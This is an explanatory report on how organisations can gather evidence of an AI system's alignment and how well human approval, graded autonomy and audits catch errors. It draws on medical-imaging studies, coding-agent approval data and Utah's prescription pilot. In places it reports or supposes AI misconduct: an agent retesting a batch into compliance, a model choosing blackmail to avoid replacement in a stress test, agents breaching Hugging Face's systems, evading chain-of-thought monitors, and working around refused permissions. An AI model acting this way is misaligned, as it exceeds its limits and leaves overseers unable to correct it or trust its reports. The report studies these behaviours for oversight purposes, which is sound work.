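The camera's model labels each picture "accept" or "reject". It does not change after testing, and it has no tools and no memory of earlier tablets. The picture doesn't show whether an order is late or whether anyone is watching. The model has no aims that could conflict with the factory's, so it can only make mistakes of competence, which ordinary testing can measure. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only parties that people see as acting with volition, which suggests that questions of benevolence and integrity don't apply to a camera. The Therac-25 and MCAS had no aims of their own either, and better testing and independent limits would probably have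 prevented their accidents.

This argument is right about the camera. The people who labelled its training pictures might have been too lenient with chipped tablets, which would, in a sense, give it the wrong objective. But a fixed model would classify chipped tablets the same way in a test as in use, so a test with enough correctly labelled ones would expose the problem. Demanding separate evidence of the camera's alignment would waste effort.

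The argument gets weaker as a system receives more information and more freedom. Suppose an equally fixed model scores whole batches, and the records include delivery dates. If past reviewers were more lenient with late batches, the model may learn to be lenient too. It still has no aims, but delivery pressure now affects its decisions, and the plant has to test for that. If the plant instead uses a language model that also reads staff emails, the model may learn that an inspection is due next week and behave differently that week than in a quiet month. If the plant also lets this model order laboratory tests, the model could get a bad batch through by repeating a test until one result passes, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance" when people do it.

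Alignment therefore becomes a separate question once a system has information about whether anyone is checking or how much is at stake. It becomes much more important once the system can choose actions that nobody listed in advance. Both conditions depend more on how the plant sets up the system than on the type of model. One simple precaution is to withhold delivery dates, customer names and stock levels from the release system. Staff would also have to check that nothing else in the record, such as a code for urgent orders, reveals the same information.

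### What could count as evidence of alignment?

The plant can test for the effect of pressure. It could take 300 borderline batch records and make two copies of each, identical except that one shows a delivery on schedule and the other a delivery a week late. If the system releases more of the late ones, it is applying something other than the release criteria. If no decision changes, the rule of three suggests that lateness alters fewer than 1% of decisions on such records, at least when the system doesn't treat them as a test. This test is inexpensive and gives fairly strong evidence, but only about the pressures that someone thought to vary. AISI considers it an urgent and open question how to find failures that earlier models have not shown. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

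More extreme tests are harder to interpret. In an Anthropic study, a model could resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told the AI news site Transformer that they closed off options until the harmful one was the best one left, although the model could always have accepted its replacement. The article, *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, also quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who emphasized that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Such a test can show that a model is capable of a harmful choice, but it gives almost no idea of how often the model would make one at work.

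A clean test result is also ambiguous without some other kind of evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might reasonably become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Audits examine what a system has already done. After its incidents, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Auditors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but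 the monitoring was not running on the tests involved. An internal team had also seen early signs in late May, but the leaders handling the first security problem in July did not know what those signs meant.

Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. CyberScoop reported that models in AISI's tests often cheated without any written reasoning about it. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI had seen evasion mainly under such instructions, so the finding doesn't show that the model tends to evade monitors on its own.

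Outside auditors depend on the developer's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but their investigation covered about a week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

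Inspecting a model's internal states would avoid relying on what the model writes or does while someone is watching. Researchers look for patterns in the model's numerical activity that correspond to, say, recognising a test. An engineer can calculate how much the delivery date contributes to each score in a small batch-scoring model, but nobody can yet read a large language model's objectives in this way. For now, inspection can support the other evidence but cannot replace it. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that developers need methods of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

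A *safety case*, as AISI uses the term, brings the evidence together in a structured argument that developers can safely train or use a system in one specific setting. The easiest safety case to make is that the system is unable to cause the harm, so its alignment doesn't matter. AISI published a template for such arguments in 2024. They can go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. An argument that OpenAI's best public model couldn't break into such a network would have lasted only a few months. A safety case can also be wrong despite being stated with confidence, as AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 was.

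The plant could write a short, convincing safety case for the tablet camera, based on its fixed model, its two possible outputs and its test results. For an agent that reads emails and orders laboratory tests, the plant would have to claim that the agent behaves the same when unobserved, which the available evidence only partly supports. The plant would do better to base its case on something it can verify, such as the fact that the agent has no way to mark a batch as released.

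## Does human approval of each action catch the errors?

People who approve each action catch some errors, but the share they catch varies widely. In one 2026 experiment, people stopped only about 14% of plainly dangerous commands. But in a large trial of breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it. Much depends on whether the person still examines the case or only the system's answer.

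### What an approver can add

The approver may have information the system lacks. A reviewer at the hypothetical drug plant might remember that an operator complained last week about a sticking valve, which no batch record mentions. She can also stop the batch by refusing approval, and she has a reason to look carefully because she has to answer for the decision. These reasons support the FDA's demand that a person clear an AI agent's output.

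Suppose the release system misses 1 in 100 of the plant's 20 defective batches a year. With no reviewer, 0.2 defective batches a year reach patients, or one every five years. A reviewer who catches 80% of those misses cuts this to 0.04, or one every 25 years. A reviewer who catches 10% leaves 0.18, or one every five and a half years, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

The plant could not tell from experience which kind of reviewer it had. She would approve about 980 batches a year, and one in 4,900 of those would be defective, which is about one every five years. Her record at finding defects without the system wouldn't settle it either, because the plant needs to know how many she catches of the defects the system misses. An impurity faint enough to escape the software is probably hard for her to notice too.

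### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason to expect a low catch rate comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on operators in process industries such as chemicals. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest cases and lose the easy ones that used to give them practice. Their manual skills fade without use, and so does their knowledge of the process, which people develop by acting and seeing the results. Yet when an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than average.

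Early automated plants partly avoided this problem because the people watching the machines had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge doubted that later generations of operators would have those skills.

Watching the machine is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to reject.

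Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and did not run an experiment. The operators she described had to rescue a running process, sometimes within minutes, whereas a batch in storage can wait while the reviewer reads. The limit on attention therefore matters less for batch release than for a control room. Her points about losing practice and about checking a decision-maker more capable than oneself apply equally to the reviewer.

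### Automation bias in medical images

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence of it, because researchers can choose cases where they already know the right answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These drops overstate the harm of having the system, since correct suggestions may have helped, and real systems are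 wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. These percentages come from only 30 readings each, but in both experiments experience gave some protection.

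For the plant, a missed defect is worse than a false alarm. Sánchez describes a study of such misses, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the plant's reviewer likewise caught 39% of the system's misses, about 0.12 defective batches a year would still go out. With only ten readers and deliberately difficult cases, the study can't give a precise rate, but it suggests that people search less well after a machine has found nothing.

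People may defer to advice from any source, not just from machines. In another experiment, physicians given wrong advice did about as badly when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval could therefore catch fewer errors than the plant's managers expect.

### When people and AI do better together

The breast-screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common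 in the AI group, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers.

The radiologists could check a marked area by looking at it. Checking a decision such as "release this batch" takes nearly as much work as making it. In a trial of 50 physicians diagnosing written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

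MASAI shows that AI can improve on people, but the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether a person can improve on AI, which is the question for the plant. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does.

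On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from the same research group illustrate the difference. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

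Human review could also make the plant's results worse if the reviewer can release batches the system has stopped as well as block batches it would release. The system stops 19.8 of the 20 defective batches a year, on average. If the reviewer releases 1 in 20 of those by mistake, she puts about one defective batch a year on the market, five times as many as the system misses. If she can only block batches, her mistakes can delay sound batches but cannot release more defective ones. The plant would then need another way to decide whether to release held batches, such as further laboratory tests.

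The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and people and AI working together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. However, the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the studies that divided the task may have differed from the others in other ways.

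### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy helps doctors find adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial reported by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 55% of patients with the software, compared with 40% without it. How well do doctors who have used the software find adenomas when they go back to working without it?

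*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

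That is a worrying drop for three months, but the software may not have caused it. The doctors were also busier, so they may have been tired or rushed. The analysis included 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period, counting those done with the software, and 795 from the earlier one. The patients differed too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting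 rate once the researchers accounted for the type of patient.

The Norwegian study followed doctors for longer and planned its comparison in advance, so it deserves somewhat more weight. But it would have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find the smallest growths. Its experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. Neither study covers people who have spent years approving a system's decisions. Bainbridge's prediction about skill remains plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

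### Approval fatigue

AI coding agents ask for permission far more often than a drug plant releases batches. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

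*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may reject a plan because they dislike it, even if it isn't dangerous.

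Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is more informative. It replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Those results also give a rough estimate of how much a person adds to an automatic check. The checker let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. So people did even worse on the commands the software missed than on dangerous commands in general. At the plant, a 5% catch rate would leave 0.19 defective batches a year instead of 0.2.

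The testers probably did worse than people do at work, because they were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing real to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify asking its users for approval less often. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even careful users can miss errors. In 31 of the 290 reports, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but approving it allows everything in the script. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, describes an agent that kept trying other routes after its user had refused several requests. The user could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit they had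 tried to set.

Some people respond by moving from approval to supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more. That may be a sensible use of attention when they can undo a bad change to code. It would work poorly for drug batch release, because it is too late to interrupt once the batch has left.

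The plant's reviewer handles only 19 batches a week, so she should suffer less from volume. Her difficulty is that defective batches are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Among the batches the system recommends for release, defective ones would be about 50 times rarer than the tools were in that 1% condition.

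### Errors that no single approval reveals

At the packaging site, a tool trained on sterile manufacturing never rated a deviation as high risk. Even a tireless reviewer could have approved the faulty ratings, because "medium" was believable for almost any single event. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the mistake appeared only when reviewers compared months of results.

If 10% of a site's deviations deserve a high rating, one lower rating is no evidence of a fault. But if the tool worked properly, the chance of 30 ratings in a row without a high one would be about 4%, and the chance of 100 in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. Someone who looked at the whole series would know that something was wrong without knowing which rating to change.

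The failure of Epic's sepsis model was hidden for the same reason, since doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez gives another example, an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost instead of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the algorithm selected too few of them. Researchers found this by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 patients, and a nurse approving referrals one at a time would have been unlikely to notice it.

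### Article 14 and Green's criticism

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

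These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's lists don't include the manufacture of medicines, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the plant's release system.

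The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The training didn't eliminate this effect, and the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because all the physicians had been trained.

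In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame its overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

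His demand for evidence is reasonable, and the plant could meet it, although his survey concerns governments and predates the Act's final text. People can sometimes improve on a machine, as the bird pictures show. But if managers accept a riskier release system because a reviewer will check it, they should first find out what share of its misses she catches.

### Which remedies have been tested?

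*Seeded errors* are mistakes that an organisation plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The method can measure a reviewer's performance with few cases. If a drug factory slipped ten faulty records a year into the reviewer's pile, each with a recommendation to release, a reviewer who catches 80% of them on average would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least five, while one who catches 10% would almost never find that many. The planted defects would have to resemble the ones the system really misses.

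Ten a year would probably not keep her alert, since they would make up only about 1% of the records. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and most failed. Only a short burst of practice worked, in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. The benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare again.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 work, is consistent with that. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when people learned the outcomes of their decisions, although the reanalysis compared different studies rather than varying the feedback in an experiment. A batch reviewer rarely gets such feedback unless the plant creates it. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often the computer fails, because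 operators would stop trusting it. The plant could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it deliberately inserts errors and revealing each one afterwards.

The support for *reviewing trends* comes from cases like the packaging site, not from trials. Reviewing trends takes few resources and can cover the reviewers as well as the system. Brice Dreamer, a consultant interviewed in O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, advises managers to investigate if the correction rate drops to zero or review time suddenly falls. Either change could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking.

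The evidence for *limits on workload* is indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, but that study did not test a cap. US rules already limit laboratory staff to 100 cervical smear slides a day. A cap would change little for a reviewer with 19 batches a week, but could matter a great deal for someone who approves every step an agent takes.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of using automation. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Reviewing a batch record is closer to those mental tasks, so practice seems worthwhile. But the Polish doctors still did nearly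 half of their colonoscopies without the software, and their detection rate fell anyway, so either that much practice wasn't enough or something else caused the fall.

The plant could also have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, which is very different from drug manufacturing. Deciding first would also lose most of the time the system was supposed to save, because the reviewer would have to read every record in full.

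## How should autonomy be raised and lowered by degrees?

An organisation should raise a system's autonomy one task at a time, based on evidence about that task, and lower it as soon as the evidence stops applying. Hospitals have long given junior doctors independence in much the same way. Several recent proposals adapt this approach to AI, though hardly anyone has tested them. Utah has put a graded scheme into practice for renewing prescriptions.

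### How doctors earn independence

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, described the medical model in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005). An *entrustable professional activity* is a unit of work, such as handing a patient over to the next shift, that a supervisor can leave to a trainee who has shown enough competence. A supervisor can't tell from good marks for general qualities such as "communication" whether she can go home and leave the trainee to do a particular job.

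The usual version has five levels. The trainee watches, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor close by, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee has a separate level for each activity, so she may admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room when she inserts a chest drain.

Supervisors consider more than skill. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (Ten Cate and Chen, 2020) lists capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency. Humility means knowing one's limits and asking for help, and a drug manufacturer would want the same from an AI agent that encounters an unfamiliar batch record.

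The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways. A hospital that trusts one junior doctor too early puts her patients at risk, but if ten plants give the same release system more autonomy too early, its flaws affect all ten at once. However, testing one copy provides evidence about every copy with the same set-up, whereas each doctor has to be assessed separately. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, while a doctor remains the same person.

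AI systems' skills are also more uneven than people's. A supervisor who sees a trainee handle a hard case can usually assume the trainee can handle easy ones. That assumption is unsafe for a model like GPT-5, which always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

Professional duty and the fear of losing their careers restrain doctors even when no rule covers the situation. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that software agents don't inherently have these restraints. Permissions that are safe to give an employee may therefore be too broad for an agent.

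### What should it take to move up a level?

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would give an outside body, such as AISI or METR, a working copy of the agent and a written case that it behaves at that level and no higher. That body would then run its own private tests. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply.

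To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then let a person approve or reject its actions, then let the person give advice, and so on until the agent succeeded often enough. Nobody has tested the scheme. A certificate would show only how much an agent involves people, since an agent could ask for a signature every time and still recommend every defective batch. But it could show whether an agent treats an automatic reply as approval, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

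Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, come closer to ten Cate's model because they give each of an agent's skills its own level. The agent begins by observing. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Apart from the step from observing to drafting, promotion depends on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a given stretch of work that a person had to correct. The agent qualifies in stretch t if

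ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃ and ρₜ ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed limit. The agent must therefore have improved over the last three stretches and must now need few corrections. If the firm has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, enough outputs must pass that as well. A person must still authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the inputs too unfamiliar.

Taken literally, the rule would exclude an agent that never needed a correction, because its correction rate could not be less than zero. That is easy to fix, but the correction rate is also a poor measure of rare errors, which is more serious. Even a system that released every batch at the hypothetical plant would need correcting only 2% of the time. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low rate can mean a reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out.

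In their experiment, they gave a language model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the first model could only look things up in an expert's material, and 0.957 after they had organised the material into guidance on the expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then recovered when the software changed how it answered. This suggests that such software can detect and correct a drop in its score. The experiment did not test promotion, so it does not show that an agent promoted by these rules would be safe.

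ExxonMobil's levels of allowed autonomy can go down as well as up. Zheng and colleagues describe how the company could limit its data-repair system to advice, let it act under supervision once staff had better ways to undo its changes, and return it to advice if conditions got worse. The company rates capability separately, so it would not have to reassess capability each time it changed the level. But the system is allowed more autonomy as "operational confidence grows", and Zheng and colleagues don't say how to measure that confidence or how much is enough.

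### Should more serious actions need more confidence?

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, tie the confidence required to the severity of the action. Their *delegation envelope* is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. For an action to be inside it, four conditions must hold: the agent has understood the task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method, and has the authority to act. Since nobody can be certain of all four, an action a is inside the envelope if

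Pr(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. For example, an agent that rebooks business trips might be free to hold a domestic fare that costs up to $200 more, but have to ask before buying the ticket.

An agent can also do something forbidden through a series of permitted steps. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a firm that lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. At the plant, ordering repeat laboratory tests and releasing batches that pass might each be acceptable, but a system allowed to do both could retest a bad batch until it passed and then release it.

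The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. It is also unclear where the probability would come from. If agents estimate it themselves, those that are confident and wrong will get the most freedom.

Shajari's *continuous authorisation* adjusts an agent's permission after a firm has granted it. A person sets the most the agent may ever do, and software expands or shrinks the actual permission within that limit as evidence arrives or lapses. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to the present situation. For example, the deviation-rating tool's results from sterile manufacturing may have been valid, but they did not apply at the packaging site.

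Each change gives the permission a new version number. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, and the software rejects the old order before it reaches the market. Likewise, if the plant's evidence lapsed on Tuesday, a batch cleared on Monday but still in storage would need to be cleared again.

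Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated stockbroker, and doesn't claim that it prevents harm elsewhere. The approach also relies on people to record what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the type of factory that supplied the test data.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions there. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

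The system can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, ranging from vitamin C to apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The agreement excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that it also excludes pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib. It also includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate, although the state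 says on its website that the system will not handle addictive substances.

Autonomy rises in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", which appears to mean 250 in total. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so a per-class rule would require 2,250 reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing, so it may have adopted that rule later.

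The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show that the overall rate was below 1.2%, but they would provide almost no evidence about flecainide. A scheme like Armesto and Kolb's would require far more evidence for flecainide than for vitamin C.

The agreement also names several performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks for them. As written, the next phase begins after a set number of patients, whatever the results. Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its founders. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. However, the study covered treating new complaints, which is a different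 task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

After about three months, physicians were still authorising every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its system's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

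TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

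The 91% still means that in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, the system would have renewed a drug when the physician wanted more information first. Most of those renewals might have done no harm. But the true number of questionable renewals could be higher, because the physicians judged each case on information the system had gathered and may have deferred to its recommendation.

The review planned for the final phase is also likely to miss rare errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one dangerous mistake a month, a 5–10% sample would include such a mistake only about once every 10 to 20 months.

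The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The board also wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who wants a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to decide whether the drug is causing it.

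The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens afterward. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the more practical question of whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

Utah put the phases in a sensible order, but before the first patient took part, it should have set pass marks and separate thresholds for the riskier drugs.

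### When is a human review worth its cost?

Whether to keep a human review depends partly on what the review prevents. Let p be the chance that a batch is defective and the system has cleared it anyway. The reviewer catches a share c of such batches, each one that reaches patients causes a loss L, and a review costs C. On average, each review prevents a loss of p × c × L, so it pays if

p × c × L > C

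At the hypothetical plant, 2% of batches are defective and the system misses 1% of those, so p is 0.0002. Suppose a defective batch that reaches patients causes a total loss of $50 million, including injuries and the recall, and a review costs $2,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of the system's misses prevents an average loss of $8,000 per batch, four times the cost of the review. If she catches only 10%, she prevents an average loss of $1,000, half the cost of the review.

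The review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. The British breast-screening readers, who caught 39% of the cancers their AI missed, would be above that, and Anthropic's testers, at about 5%, would be well below it. The plant therefore can't decide whether to keep the review until it has measured its own reviewer's catch rate, for example with planted errors.

The plant also doesn't know at first that the system misses only 1% of defective batches. After a first year without a miss, the rate could still be as high as 14%, which would raise p to 0.0028. Even a reviewer who caught only 10% of the misses would then be worth $14,000 a batch. So a cautious plant would keep a mediocre reviewer at first and might drop her later.

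The better the reviewer, the longer the plant should keep her review. If she has a 10% catch rate, the review is worth keeping until the system's miss rate falls below 2%. By the rule of three, showing that takes 150 defective batches without a miss. If she has an 80% catch rate, the miss rate has to fall below 0.25%, which takes 1,200 defective batches to show. However, managers may be more tempted to remove a good reviewer because so few bad batches get past her.

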